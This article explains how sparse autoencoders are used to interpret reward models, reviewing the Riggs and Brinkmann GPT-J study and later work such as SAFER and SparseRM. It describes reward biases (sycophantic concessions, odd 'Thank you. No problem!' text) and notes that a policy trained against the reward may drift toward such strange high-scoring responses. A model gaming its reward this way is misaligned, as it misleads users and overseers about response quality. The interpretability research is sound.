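# Sparse autoencoder features in reward models and the overlap between their directions

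## What are reward models, sparse features and feature directions?

A reward model is a language model that outputs a single number, a score for how well a response answers a prompt. Developers train it on human choices between pairs of responses and then use its scores to train another language model, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Because the score comes without an explanation, researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find out what raises or lowers it. SAEs are networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. A person can often name a feature after looking at the text that activates it.

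A reward model built on GPT-J, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, lowers its score when a response contains a URL. An SAE trained on that model has several URL features, including one for the "://" after "https" and another for the slash after ".com". Their directions in the model's activation space partly overlap. These features could be one concept that the SAE has split or several similar concepts, and any count of the reasons behind a score depends on which is true.

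### From language model to reward

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, which every layer of the network updates in turn. This vector is the activation. An ordinary language model multiplies its last activation by a large matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine the next word. A reward model has a much smaller final part. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, describe the usual construction: developers take a language model and replace its output head with one that returns a single number. If h is the final activation, the reward is

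r = w_r · h + b

where the dot multiplies matching entries and adds up the products, and b is a constant. The vector w_r is the reward direction. Whatever the network has computed about a response can affect the score only through the component of h that lies along w_r.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this activation usually comes from the last non-padding token of the response, often an end-of-sequence marker. In a model that processes text from left to right, only the activation at that position is computed from the whole response. Training usually makes one pass through the data because further passes risk overfitting. The network starts from its pretrained weights, so it presumably already has most of its concepts, such as URLs, and mainly learns how to use them to score responses.

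The GPT-J model was trained on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless (HH) dataset of about 160,000 response pairs. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic collected it. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model, saw two candidate responses at each turn and chose the more helpful one. In separate conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour, they chose the more harmful response, and the other was labelled as preferred. The labels are noisy, because Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Crowdworkers weren't expected to check facts and often preferred responses with dead links, so it is odd that the reward model gives lower scores to responses containing URLs.

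Data of this kind contain choices and no target scores. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the two. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at p_A / (p_A + p_B). Write each strength as exp(r), divide top and bottom by exp(r_A), and the probability becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))) = σ(r_A − r_B)

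where σ is the logistic function. Solving for the difference gives

r_A − r_B = log( P / (1 − P) )

so a difference in reward is the log-odds of a preference. A difference of 0 corresponds to a coin toss, 1 to a 73% chance that the judge prefers A, 2 to 88% and 3 to 95%.

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the human choice:

loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

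When the chosen and rejected responses get equal rewards, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen response's reward is 2 higher, and rises to 2.13 if it is 2 lower. The procedure amounts to logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. Adding 10 to both rewards therefore doesn't change the loss. The added constant can vary from prompt to prompt, since the two responses in a pair always share a prompt.

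A reward of 4 therefore means nothing by itself, and comparing rewards for answers to different questions is barely more informative. When Anthropic's researchers tested their models for gender bias, they called the raw scores "not directly meaningful" and used differences between scores instead. Likewise, a feature that adds 5 to the rewards of two responses to the same question has no effect on the preference between them, but a feature that adds 0.5 to only one of the rewards does.

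*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* checks whether score differences behave as log-odds by comparing the score gap within each pair with how often people had chosen the higher-scoring response. On text like the training data, models trained only on helpfulness data followed the logistic curve closely, while those trained on the full mixture were right slightly more often than their scores implied. On a separate test set, the largest model was confidently wrong about three pairs. In all three, the better response admitted ignorance and the worse one was polished but misleading.

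### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The single entries of an activation are poor units for explaining a score, because one entry often responds to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) suggested in *Toy Models of Superposition* that this happens because networks may store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. They trained a tiny network to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers. When the features were nearly always on, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When features were absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in opposite pairs, and at 90% it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere with each other, so one that is on makes its neighbours look slightly on too. This interference can be small in large spaces, because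 the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models; entries with several meanings can arise in other ways. If it holds, some feature directions must overlap, and which ones overlap may depend partly on which features occur together in the training data.

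SAEs are an attempt to undo this packing. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), one of the early papers on the method, stressed that it needs only unlabelled activations. Nobody has to say in advance which concepts to look for. Given an activation x, the encoder computes a strength for every feature i:

zᵢ = ReLU( eᵢ · x + bᵢ )

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a feature is off unless x lies far enough along its encoder direction eᵢ to overcome the threshold that bᵢ sets. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

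x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + … + b

Each dᵢ is a decoder vector, and the full set of them is the dictionary. The difference x − x̂ is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reproduce. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives the standard baseline for training:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ( |z₁| + |z₂| + |z₃| + … )

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, pushes most feature strengths to zero, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Without the penalty, a dictionary with more vectors than dimensions could reconstruct x perfectly in infinitely many ways, but few of these would be informative.

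Researchers want to keep L0, the average number of features active on a token, small. Barez and colleagues explain that gradient methods cannot penalise L0 directly because its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so researchers penalise L1 instead. But training could halve the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every activation zᵢ and doubling every decoder vector dᵢ. Most implementations prevent this by fixing the length of every decoder vector at one.

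The penalty also biases feature strengths downward. If a single feature has true strength a and a decoder vector of length one, and the SAE gives it strength z, the loss is (a − z)² + λz. This is smallest at z = a − λ/2, so the SAE underestimates the strength whenever the feature is on. This matters for crediting reward to features, since a feature's credit grows with its strength. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) splits the encoder into two parts. One determines whether a feature is on, the other estimates how strongly, and the penalty applies only to the first. In the paper's experiments, Gated SAEs needed about half as many active features for comparable reconstruction. The URL features came from an SAE of this type.

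TopK SAEs drop the penalty. They keep the k largest strengths on each input and set the rest to zero, which caps L0 at k. Zhang and colleagues used this type on Meta's Llama-3 models, with a dictionary of sixteen times as many features as there are numbers in the activation. For the 8-billion-parameter version, whose activations have 4,096 numbers, that is 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are on at once.

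### What it means for two features to overlap

A feature's direction is its decoder vector, scaled to length one. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. Because both vectors have length one, it equals their dot product. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Two features overlap when their cosine similarity is not zero.

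Suppose that, in a three-dimensional space, the feature for "://" has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the feature for the slash after ".com" has the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). Both have length one, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Their cosine is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.36, which corresponds to an angle of about 69 degrees. This overlap doesn't prove that the first entry represents "URL" and the other two represent the specific pieces. Neighbouring corners of the toy model's pentagon have a cosine of 0.31, even though those five features were unrelated and overlapped only because they had to fit in two dimensions. A real activation has thousands of dimensions, where two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so lack of room is a weaker explanation for a cosine of 0.36 there.

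The cosine similarity between two feature directions also doesn't determine how the features affect the reward. Suppose the final activation has three entries and the features have directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8), which gives a cosine similarity of 0.36. If the reward direction is (−1, 0, 0), each feature lowers the reward by 0.6 per unit of strength, entirely through the entry they share, so they have the same effect on the score. If the reward direction is (0, −1, −1), each feature lowers the reward by 0.8 per unit through an entry the other doesn't use, so the model has two separate penalties.

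All of this concerns decoder vectors, which do not determine when a feature is on. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat a feature as a pair of directions. The encoder direction determines which activations switch the feature on, and the decoder direction is what the feature then adds to the activation. Ablating a feature sets zᵢ to zero. This subtracts zᵢdᵢ from the activation and changes nothing else at that layer, so any effect on the output comes through the decoder vector.

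Liu and Deng tested this on two language models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They selected features whose decoder weights pointed to a coherent group of words and ablated each one on the prompt that activated it most. The score of the feature's top word moved by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for comparison features matched in size at the same position. Using the most strongly activating prompts favours large effects, but the gap is wide enough to show that decoder weights can predict what a feature does.

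A feature's encoder and decoder directions can differ because features overlap. If all features were perpendicular, the best detector for a direction would be that direction itself. In the example above, an encoder that used the "://" direction would register 0.36 whenever the ".com" feature was on at strength 1. It can avoid this false signal by subtracting 0.36 times the ".com" direction, which leaves (0.384, 0.8, −0.288). That vector is perpendicular to ".com" and has a cosine of 0.93 with the "://" direction. With thousands of neighbouring features, the angle between the two directions can be much larger. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a mean cosine of 0.57 between the encoder and decoder vectors of the same feature, and a closer match for features that were further from all others.

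Two features can interfere with each other unequally. The dot product of their decoder vectors is the same in either order, but the effect of feature j on the detection of feature i depends on the encoder-decoder product eᵢ · dⱼ, which generally differs from eⱼ · dᵢ. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) makes this distinction, so a table of decoder cosines can miss interference in the encoder.

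*Llama Scope* (2024) calls the two ways of looking at a dictionary the encoder view and the decoder view. The URL features are separate in the encoder view, because they activate on different characters, but close together in the decoder view, because they add similar vectors. Whether they count as one concept or several therefore depends on the view, and the decoder view matters more for the reward.

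The angles between features may also partly reflect the SAE itself. Barez and colleagues describe SAEs as a standard tool, but one with systematic failures that undermine some of the claims based on it. They advise researchers to treat a dictionary as one of several possible approximate decompositions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting positions score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A good score on those evaluations is therefore weak evidence that the angles between URL features come from the reward model.

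## What did the 2024 study of a GPT-J preference model find?

Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, found the URL features while looking for what raises or lowers the score of a GPT-J reward model. Jannik Brinkmann trained the SAEs. Logan Riggs ran the search and wrote the blog post, which uses the older term "preference model" for a reward model. Riggs wanted to check that the model rewarded qualities its developers intended, such as helpfulness and honesty, and not deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

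Riggs found features with large effects on the reward and used them to write poor responses that scored well. But a couple of hours' work did not yield a set of features that accounted for all the differences in reward. This is an early result on a weak model, and most of the tests use a few short, hand-written prompts.

### The model, the dictionaries and the sample

Riggs and Brinkmann probably studied GPT-J, although their post gives the wrong size for it. The post describes a "6.9B param model (ie GPT-J)", but GPT-J has about 6 billion parameters, and 6.9 billion is the size of Pythia-6.9B, another EleutherAI model. Riggs's Hugging Face profile, under the name Riggs Smith, lists repositories named after reward models of both kinds, but Riggs names GPT-J again in the comments. Activations have 4,096 numbers in either model, so the uncertainty doesn't affect questions about angles between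 features.

Brinkmann trained six gated SAEs on activations from layers 2, 8, 12, 14, 16 and 20. GPT-J has 28 layers, so even layer 20 is well before the reward head. Each SAE has about 32,000 features. The exact number is probably 32,768, or eight features for every number in the activation. Each file in Elriggs's repository *rm*, which appears to hold the released SAEs, is 1.07 gigabytes, the size of an encoder and decoder that wide at four bytes per number.

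The training text was about 125 million tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and the HH dataset. That is a lot even compared with later work on reward models. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also used SAEs, to detect and reduce unstable preferences. That project's SAEs had a width of 16,384 features and were trained on about 16 million tokens, all from the harmlessness part of HH, according to *SAE Checkpoints for Preference Instability Detection and Mitigation* (Liu, 2026).

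The search itself covered only 2,000 pairs of responses, or 1.3% of the data. Riggs removed the longest HH conversations (99% have fewer than 870 tokens, but one has about 11,000), scored the rest with the reward model and kept the pairs with the largest reward gap between the chosen and the rejected response. Such pairs are a good place to look for features with large effects, but Riggs acknowledges that this sample would miss many features relevant to the reward elsewhere in the dataset. If the ranking used the chosen reward minus the rejected one, as the wording suggests, the sample also leaves out the pairs that the model got most badly wrong.

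### From 32,000 features to a shortlist of 300

The direct way to rank features is to ablate each one on every response and rerun the rest of the network. With 2,000 pairs, or 4,000 responses, that could take 131 million runs for a single layer. Many of these runs would be unnecessary, since ablating a feature has no effect on a response where it is off, but a very large number would remain.

Attribution patching gets an estimate for all the features from one gradient. Let g(t) be the gradient of the reward with respect to the activation at token t, which is a vector of 4,096 numbers. Each gives the change in reward per unit of a very small change in the matching entry of the activation. Ablating feature i removes zᵢ(t)dᵢ at token t, so if the reward responded in a straight line, it would change by

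Δrᵢ ≈ −Σₜ zᵢ(t) · ( dᵢ · g(t) )

where Σₜ adds up the effects over all tokens. For a feature that is on at one token with strength 5, and whose direction has a dot product of −0.3 with the gradient there, the estimate is +1.5. Ablating this feature should raise the reward, so it is what Riggs calls a negative feature.

This saves computation because g(t) is the same for every feature. One forward pass and one backward pass give the gradient at all tokens, and the remaining steps are dot products.

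A gradient describes small changes, however, and an ablation is often a large one. A feature's effect has to pass from layer 12 through more than a dozen later layers, and attention has to carry it from the token where the feature is active to the last token, where the head computes the reward. The reward therefore may not change linearly with the feature's strength. Suppose the model subtracts 1 point per unit of a URL feature, up to a maximum penalty of 2, and the feature has a strength of 5. Ablating it raises the reward by 2. But the penalty has already reached its maximum, so making the feature slightly weaker wouldn't change the reward, and the gradient and the estimate are both 0.

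Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient over several points on the way from the original activation to the ablated one. Riggs used four:

Δrᵢ ≈ −Σₜ zᵢ(t) · dᵢ · ( g₁(t) + g₂(t) + g₃(t) + g₄(t) ) / 4

In the example, the points could be strengths of 5, 3.75, 2.5 and 1.25. The gradient is 0 at the first three and −1 at the last, so the average is −0.25 and the estimate is 1.25. That is still too low, but it is large enough for the feature to be noticed. As more points are added, the average approaches an integral, and the estimate becomes exact if only one feature is faded out. In practice, researchers usually fade out all of a layer's features together so that they can use the same few gradients for every feature.

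Riggs used these estimates to choose the 300 most important features, then ablated them one at a time and measured the actual change in reward. Riggs estimated that ablating all 32,000 would have taken about a hundred times as much computation.

The ablations correct only some of the errors in the gradient estimates. If the gradients overestimate a feature's effect, the feature makes the shortlist and ablating it shows how small the effect is, but a feature whose effect they underestimate may never be shortlisted or ablated.

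Ablating one feature at a time can also mislead when several features have the same effect, as the URL features may. Suppose two features, each with a strength of 3, share a maximum penalty of 2. If either one is ablated, the other is enough to keep the penalty at its maximum, so each appears to have no effect. Ablating both raises the reward by 2. Four-step integrated gradients, with both features fading together, would credit each with 0.75, and the single ablations would then wrongly discard that credit. Riggs ablated related features together in many of the later tests, which partly guards against this.

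Most features did not matter for the reward. Some top-ranked features were also uninformative, because they are active on almost all text or reflect outlier dimensions, the few entries of an activation that take unusually large values. Riggs therefore recommends starting with a hypothesis about a bias, writing examples and counterexamples of it, running attribution patching on all of them, and investigating the features that affect only the examples.

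### Features that lower the reward

Feature 11612 in layer 12 is active on the word "know" after "I don't", with a strength of about 50, compared with about 15 on words such as "say" and "of". In one HH pair, ablating it raised the reward of the chosen response from 4.79 to 6.02 and left the rejected response unchanged, because the feature was off throughout that response. This rise of 1.23 multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen response by 3.4. The feature pushed the reward in the wrong direction here, since it lowered the score of the response the crowdworker had preferred.

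Riggs then tried some hand-written completions. "I don't know" got a reward of −7.19, lower than the rewards for "Paris is the capital of France." and a "yo mama" joke. Ablating feature 11612 raised the reward of every completion that activated it but did not close the gap. Punctuation explained part of the remaining difference, since completions with it scored higher. Anthropic's largest reward model also underrated admissions of ignorance in a few pairs, so this bias may not be unique to GPT-J.

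A second group of features lowers the reward when the assistant repeats itself. In Riggs's test conversation, the completion that answered the user's request directly scored worst of four acceptable ones, apparently because it repeated an earlier answer. Ablating one repetition feature did not close the gap in reward. After Riggs changed the assistant's earlier answer to the wording of the best-scoring completion, the same ablation closed most of it. Riggs suspected that the SAE had split repetition into several features and used attribution patching to find another, feature 18119, which is active on punctuation after repeated text. Ablating both features brought the rewards for three of the four completions level.

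This is one of the better-tested results. Riggs repeated the experiment with five questions, such as who wrote *To Kill a Mockingbird*, and four paraphrases, and averaged the results. The ablations had the largest effect on exact repeats, a small effect on paraphrases and none on unrelated control responses, as one would expect if the features respond to repetition. Some of the gap remained even after Riggs ablated the few features with the next-largest effects on the reward.

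The third group consists of URL features. Responses with made-up URLs scored below an irrelevant fact about Paris. Riggs calls this "clear misalignment". Neither ablating one URL feature nor ablating the top five closed this gap. Together, those five cover "https", slashes, full stops and endings such as "com" and "org".

### Features that raise the reward

The oddest positive feature is active on "No problem!", but only if "Thank you" comes before it. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to "France's capital is Paris." raised the reward substantially, although no assistant should thank itself and then reply. Riggs found four features involved in this:

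| Feature | What it is active on |
|---|---|
| 17168 | "Thank you!" |
| 32744 | "No problem!" after "thank you" |
| 28839 | "problem" after "thank you no" |
| 131 | punctuation after "thank you" |

Riggs put the phrase before or after two versions of the correct answer, in several variants, and ablated the features. The reward fell all the way back to that of the plain answer in only two variants, both using the wording "The capital of France is Paris." In another, it fell a long way but not completely. The rewards for control responses did not change. As with URLs, the dictionary split a short piece of text among several features.

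A response could also get a much higher reward by telling the user "You're right" and conceding a mistake. Ablating three features, one for "I stand corrected" and two for "You're right", removed part of this increase. The effect also held for questions about who wrote *Huckleberry Finn*, which mammal is the largest and how many planets there are. Of the biases in the study, this is the closest to the sycophancy that Riggs had set out to check for.

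Riggs chose these examples because they looked interesting. Many other features seemed to track helpfulness, such as being on topic or using correct grammar, but the post hardly covers them. The examples therefore don't show that the model scores responses mainly on URLs and thank-yous.

### What the ablations did not explain

Almost every test left part of the reward gap unexplained. One possible reason is that an ablation removes one or more features from a single response, while a reward gap compares two different texts. Replacing a URL with a sentence about Paris also changes the length, punctuation, grammar and topic, and each change may have its own effect on the reward. Riggs raises the same difficulty in matching an edit to a feature. If a feature is active on "!", it isn't clear whether the matching edit is to delete the mark or replace it with a full stop.

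Part of the effect may also be in the SAE's reconstruction error, which an ablation does not change. And an ablation removes a feature's contribution at only one layer, so later layers may still detect that a response contains a URL from the remaining information, such as the website's name. The study doesn't separate these causes, so the unexplained part of the gap is a poor guide to how many reward features the SAE missed.

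Features active on film titles and the names of famous people affected the reward in the HH data, but Riggs could not write prompts that exploited them. Riggs later suspected that they belong to a larger group of features for items in a list, much as the URL features belong together, but did not test this. A feature label based on the most strongly activating text can be too narrow, and a prompt based on that label may then miss what the model responds to.

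The SAEs for later layers had features that were harder to interpret, and they explained less of the variation in the activations for a given L0. The SAE for layer 20 had a large squared error relative to that variation, yet its reconstructions had a high cosine similarity with the originals, which Riggs found strange. This can happen when all activations share a large common component. Suppose half of them are (100, 3) and half are (100, −3), and the SAE reconstructs both as (100, 0). The cosine similarity is above 0.999, but the SAE has captured none of the difference between them. It is unknown whether this happened at layer 20. Riggs suggests that activations in later layers, especially in a reward model, may not be sparse sums of features. That would be unfortunate, because features closer to the reward head affect the reward through fewer steps.

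### What the study reported about overlap

Overlap was a side observation in this study. Riggs reports it for one pair of features, both related to repetition. Feature 18119 has a cosine similarity of 0.1428 with the first repetition feature, making it that feature's fifth-closest match in the dictionary. Riggs writes that this "isn't high, but still significant for 4k-dimensional space", and does not calculate the similarity expected by chance.

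Four other features were closer in direction to the first repetition feature than feature 18119 was, and Riggs does not report that any of them had to do with repetition. Riggs found feature 18119 by its effect on the reward and only then checked its cosine similarity to the first. So this case doesn't show that one can find related reward features by searching for similar directions.

There is no figure for the cosine similarity between the URL features. In the post, Riggs describes it as "very high", but the claim in a later comment is that many features with a large URL-related effect on the reward had "above-random" similarity. These claims are quite different, since a cosine of 0.14 might be above random but would not be very high. Neither statement comes with a list of pairs, a comparison with other features of similar frequency, or a count of URL features that do not overlap.

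Riggs's explanation, given in the comments, is that SAEs find the relevant features but "inefficiently compressed", and that an ideal SAE would not separate the URL features at all. Riggs cited work on day-of-the-week features, which lie on a circle, as a similar case. Riggs attributed the model's penalty on URLs to the HH dataset and to the model's weakness at telling chosen responses from rejected ones.

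These two remarks appear in the same comment but explain different findings. Inefficient compression would explain why the dictionary has several similar URL features where one might do, while flawed preference data and a weak model would explain why URLs lower the reward. A perfect SAE trained on the same model might have a single URL feature with just as large a penalty. If the model had been trained on better data, it might have no URL penalty, but its SAE could still have a dozen overlapping URL features. Riggs did not consider whether the training data could also have caused the overlap.

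### Objections and replies

One commenter doubted that the SAE was necessary. Researchers at AI companies already read high-scoring responses and notice that these are often longer or contain more thank-yous. They then edit a response and score it again to check whether such a difference affects the score. They have found strong biases this way, such as a preference for long answers, and the commenter asked whether this method would have found the same biases in this study.

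Riggs conceded that the method, as it stood, was unlikely to find all the spurious features in a large dataset, but defended it for narrower uses. If a response scores suspiciously well, the SAE can show which features distinguish it from another response. It can also reveal side effects of editing the text. For instance, shortening a response to test for length bias might also remove the full stop at the end, which changes the reward too.

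Judging by the reported findings, the commenter had the stronger argument. Riggs did not run the simpler method for comparison, and most of the biases in the post are fixed phrases or strings that an attentive reader could have spotted. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, found with a simple text search that URLs are far more common in rejected HH responses than in chosen ones. Unlike editing, ablation can remove one influence while leaving every word of the response in place. Whether that justifies training an SAE depends on biases that are harder to see in the text, and the study has no clear example of one.

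Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, found the features "very superficial" and suggested two possible explanations. SAEs may be able to express only simple features, while the model also performs more complex computations that compensate for its crude first reactions, or preference learning may really be that crude. Riggs favoured the second explanation for this model ("just very dumb") but would have been very surprised to find the same problems in the reward model behind ChatGPT.

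The rewards for the hand-written responses partly answer Gwern's question, because they come directly from the reward model, without the SAE. Made-up URLs scored worse than an irrelevant fact, and "Thank you. No problem!" raised the score, so those biases are in the reward model. But the SAE could still distort the impression of how much else the reward model contains. A dictionary that captures simple features well and complex ones badly would yield a list of crude biases even from a sophisticated model. Part of the gaps is unexplained, so this remains possible.

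Nostalgebraist pointed out that in many HH pairs the chosen response is the one with the URL, and that the reward model might handle these pairs correctly, either because other features outweigh the penalty or because the URL features are weaker there. Nostalgebraist also argued that the hand-written responses are unlike anything an assistant trained on HH would write, so they may show only that the model is unreliable on unfamiliar text. Riggs agreed that this probably applied to "Thank you. No problem!", because as far as Riggs knew, the assistant in the HH data never says both halves itself. The "I don't know" example gives some support to the idea that other features can outweigh the penalty. If it came from the 2,000 high-gap pairs, the model still scored the chosen response well above the rejected one despite the penalty.

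Unfamiliar text matters in practice, though, because a language model trained to maximise reward may learn to produce it. Another commenter took the results as a reason to keep a model close to its original behaviour during such training, so that it doesn't drift towards strange responses that happen to score well.

Riggs's evidence that the model is weak is questionable. The average gap between chosen and rejected rewards was 1.04 over the whole dataset of about 156,000 pairs, and 1.36 over the roughly 136,000 training pairs. A gap of 1.36 corresponds to 80% confidence in the human choice, which isn't obviously low for labels as noisy as those in HH. The two averages also imply a gap of about −1.1 on the remaining 20,000 pairs, which would mean that the model scored the rejected response higher there on average. Either the model did very badly on data outside its training set, or the two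 figures come from different samples.

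## By what other methods are the features behind a reward identified?

Riggs used attribution patching to rank features by their estimated effect on the reward, then checked the top 300 by ablation. Most later methods start from a comparison. They run two sets of responses through a model, such as chosen and rejected ones, and keep the features whose activations differ most between the sets. This is cheap, since it needs neither gradients nor ablations, but it measures only part of what matters. To a first approximation, a feature's share of the reward gap between responses A and B is

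(strength in A − strength in B) × (change in reward per unit of strength)

and comparing activations gives only the difference in strength. Suppose one feature is 10 units stronger in chosen responses but changes the reward by just 0.01 per unit. It accounts for 0.1 of the gap. Another is only 1 unit stronger but adds 0.5 per unit, so it accounts for 0.5. Ranking by contrast puts these two in the wrong order.

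A comparison also picks up everything else that differs between the two sets. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues relied on such comparisons in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2024), though they studied language models tuned with human feedback and not reward models. In one task, the reward was the sum of sentiment scores for single words, so they knew the true reward exactly. They trained SAEs on the five layers whose weights had changed most during tuning. They then used triples such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful" to train probes (small predictors) to estimate a text's feedback from the SAE outputs.

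Marks and colleagues acknowledge that a few triples may differ in irrelevant ways, but argue that in a large and varied dataset only the intended contrast will fit the labels. This holds for accidental differences, which average out, but not for systematic ones. If the positive versions are usually longer, more data makes it easier for a probe to learn length.

An earlier blog post by Marks, Abdullah and colleagues gives an example of a skewed sample. They trained SAEs on Pythia-70m, a very small language model, before and after tuning it to write positive text about films. GPT-4 then described the 50 features that matched best across two dictionaries of different sizes. Opinions or reviews of films appeared in 21 of the 50 descriptions for the tuned model, but also in 13 of the 50 for the base model. A quarter of a general-purpose model's features are unlikely to be about film reviews. Marks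 and colleagues blame the sample, which consisted entirely of film reviews. On such text, a feature for negative opinions looks the same as a feature for negative opinions of films. Matching features across dictionaries didn't help, because both dictionaries came from the same reviews.

A tuned model also gives only indirect evidence about the reward. For example, if the model rarely wrote URLs before tuning, a penalty on URLs might not detectably change it.

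### Chosen against rejected responses

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, compared activations in the reward model itself. They built reward models from the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama-3.2, using about 102,000 preference pairs concerned with safety. Their SAEs have 16,384 features and read activations three quarters of the way through the network, at the last token of each sentence. Let h⁺ᵢ be the total strength of feature i over all chosen responses, and h⁻ᵢ its total over all rejected ones. The feature's score is

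sᵢ = (h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ) / (h⁺ᵢ + h⁻ᵢ + C)

where C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features. If C is 100, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores 0.4, while one with totals of 3 and 1 scores only 0.02. Without C, both would score 0.5, and features that were on a handful of times could fill the top of the ranking. The drawback is that a rare feature cannot rank highly, however much it affects the reward.

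Length can also affect the score, because the totals are not divided by the number of sentences. Suppose a feature has strength 1 at the end of every sentence, and the chosen responses have 400 sentences but the rejected ones only 200. With C at 100, the feature scores 0.29 even though it doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of response.

GPT-4o then rated the top-ranked features for relevance to safety on a scale from 1 to 5, and Shi and colleagues kept 32 that got a 5. On a random sample of 500 features, human raters gave the same rating as GPT-4o more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than 2. The filter is sensible for finding safety features, but it would discard features for punctuation or URLs even if they had a large effect on the reward, and someone looking for unintended biases would want to keep those.

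To test the 32 features, Shi and colleagues used them to rank the preference pairs. A pair ranks highly if the chosen response has more activation per token on the safe features, and less on the unsafe ones, than the rejected response. They flipped the labels of the highest-ranked pairs, trained new reward models on the altered data and measured their accuracy on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. These are the results, in percent, with 5% of labels flipped:

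| How they chose the pairs to flip | Safety, 1B | Chat, 1B | Safety, 3B | Chat, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flips | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| Largest reward gap | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| Safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Flipping labels on pairs chosen by the features lowered safety accuracy by about 20 points and did not harm chat accuracy. Shi and colleagues also ranked the pairs by scores from GPT-4o-mini, a smaller language model. Flipping 5% of labels using that ranking left the 1B model's safety accuracy at 91.9% and cut its chat accuracy to 76.8%. Ranking by the features therefore picked out safety-relevant pairs that GPT-4o-mini's direct judgement did not. Shi and colleagues did not test a simpler baseline, such as a search for refusal phrases, which might find many of the same pairs because several of the features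 respond to refusals.

Removing bad pairs had a much smaller effect. When Shi and colleagues deleted the lowest-ranked 4%, safety accuracy rose from 92.3% to 94.2% in the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% in the larger one. These gains are not much bigger than the 0.9 points the smaller model gained in safety accuracy from flipping 0.5% of labels at random, which is presumably noise.

Retraining shows that the features can be used to find influential training pairs, but not that the reward model uses them when it scores a response. Shi and colleagues tested this in a small steering experiment, multiplying the strength of one feature, related to refusals and discouraging violence, by five. The rewards of chosen responses rose by an average of 1.04 on 20 safety pairs and 0.02 on 20 chat pairs. The chat result is not very informative, because the feature is almost always zero on those pairs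 and multiplying it then changes nothing. The rise on safety pairs is evidence of a causal effect, but for only one of the 32 features.

Some of the labels also seem inconsistent with the scores. The top-ranked feature, 1472, has a score of 0.59, so it is more active in chosen responses, yet GPT-4o described it as content that promotes harmful or discriminatory themes. This could be because refusals often name the harm they decline to help with. Conversely, feature 11702 is listed among the unsafe features but is active on text about respect and avoiding violence. It may track excessive caution, since one of its examples is a rejected response that refuses to give tips for the video game *Dark Souls*. Both labels describe a topic, which doesn't determine which response people preferred.

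Shi and colleagues also mapped the decoder vectors into two dimensions with UMAP, which is designed to keep close neighbours together. Safety features formed clusters, which suggests that their directions overlap, but the map doesn't give cosine similarities.

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used preference contrasts to build a reward model instead of explaining an existing one. The team started from ordinary language models, such as Google's Gemma-2-9B, and public SAEs. For each feature, they compared how often it was active at the last token of chosen and rejected responses. They kept the 128 features most associated with chosen responses and the 128 most associated with rejected ones. Under this rule, a weak activation counts as much as a strong one.

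SparseRM then takes the dot product of the activation with each selected decoder vector and feeds the 256 results to a small network, which outputs the reward. These dot products are not feature strengths. Ignoring the constant and the reconstruction error, the dot product for feature i is

dᵢ · x = zᵢ + Σⱼ zⱼ ( dᵢ · dⱼ )

where the sum runs over all the other features. As in the earlier example of the two URL features, overlap can therefore produce a large input for a feature that is off.

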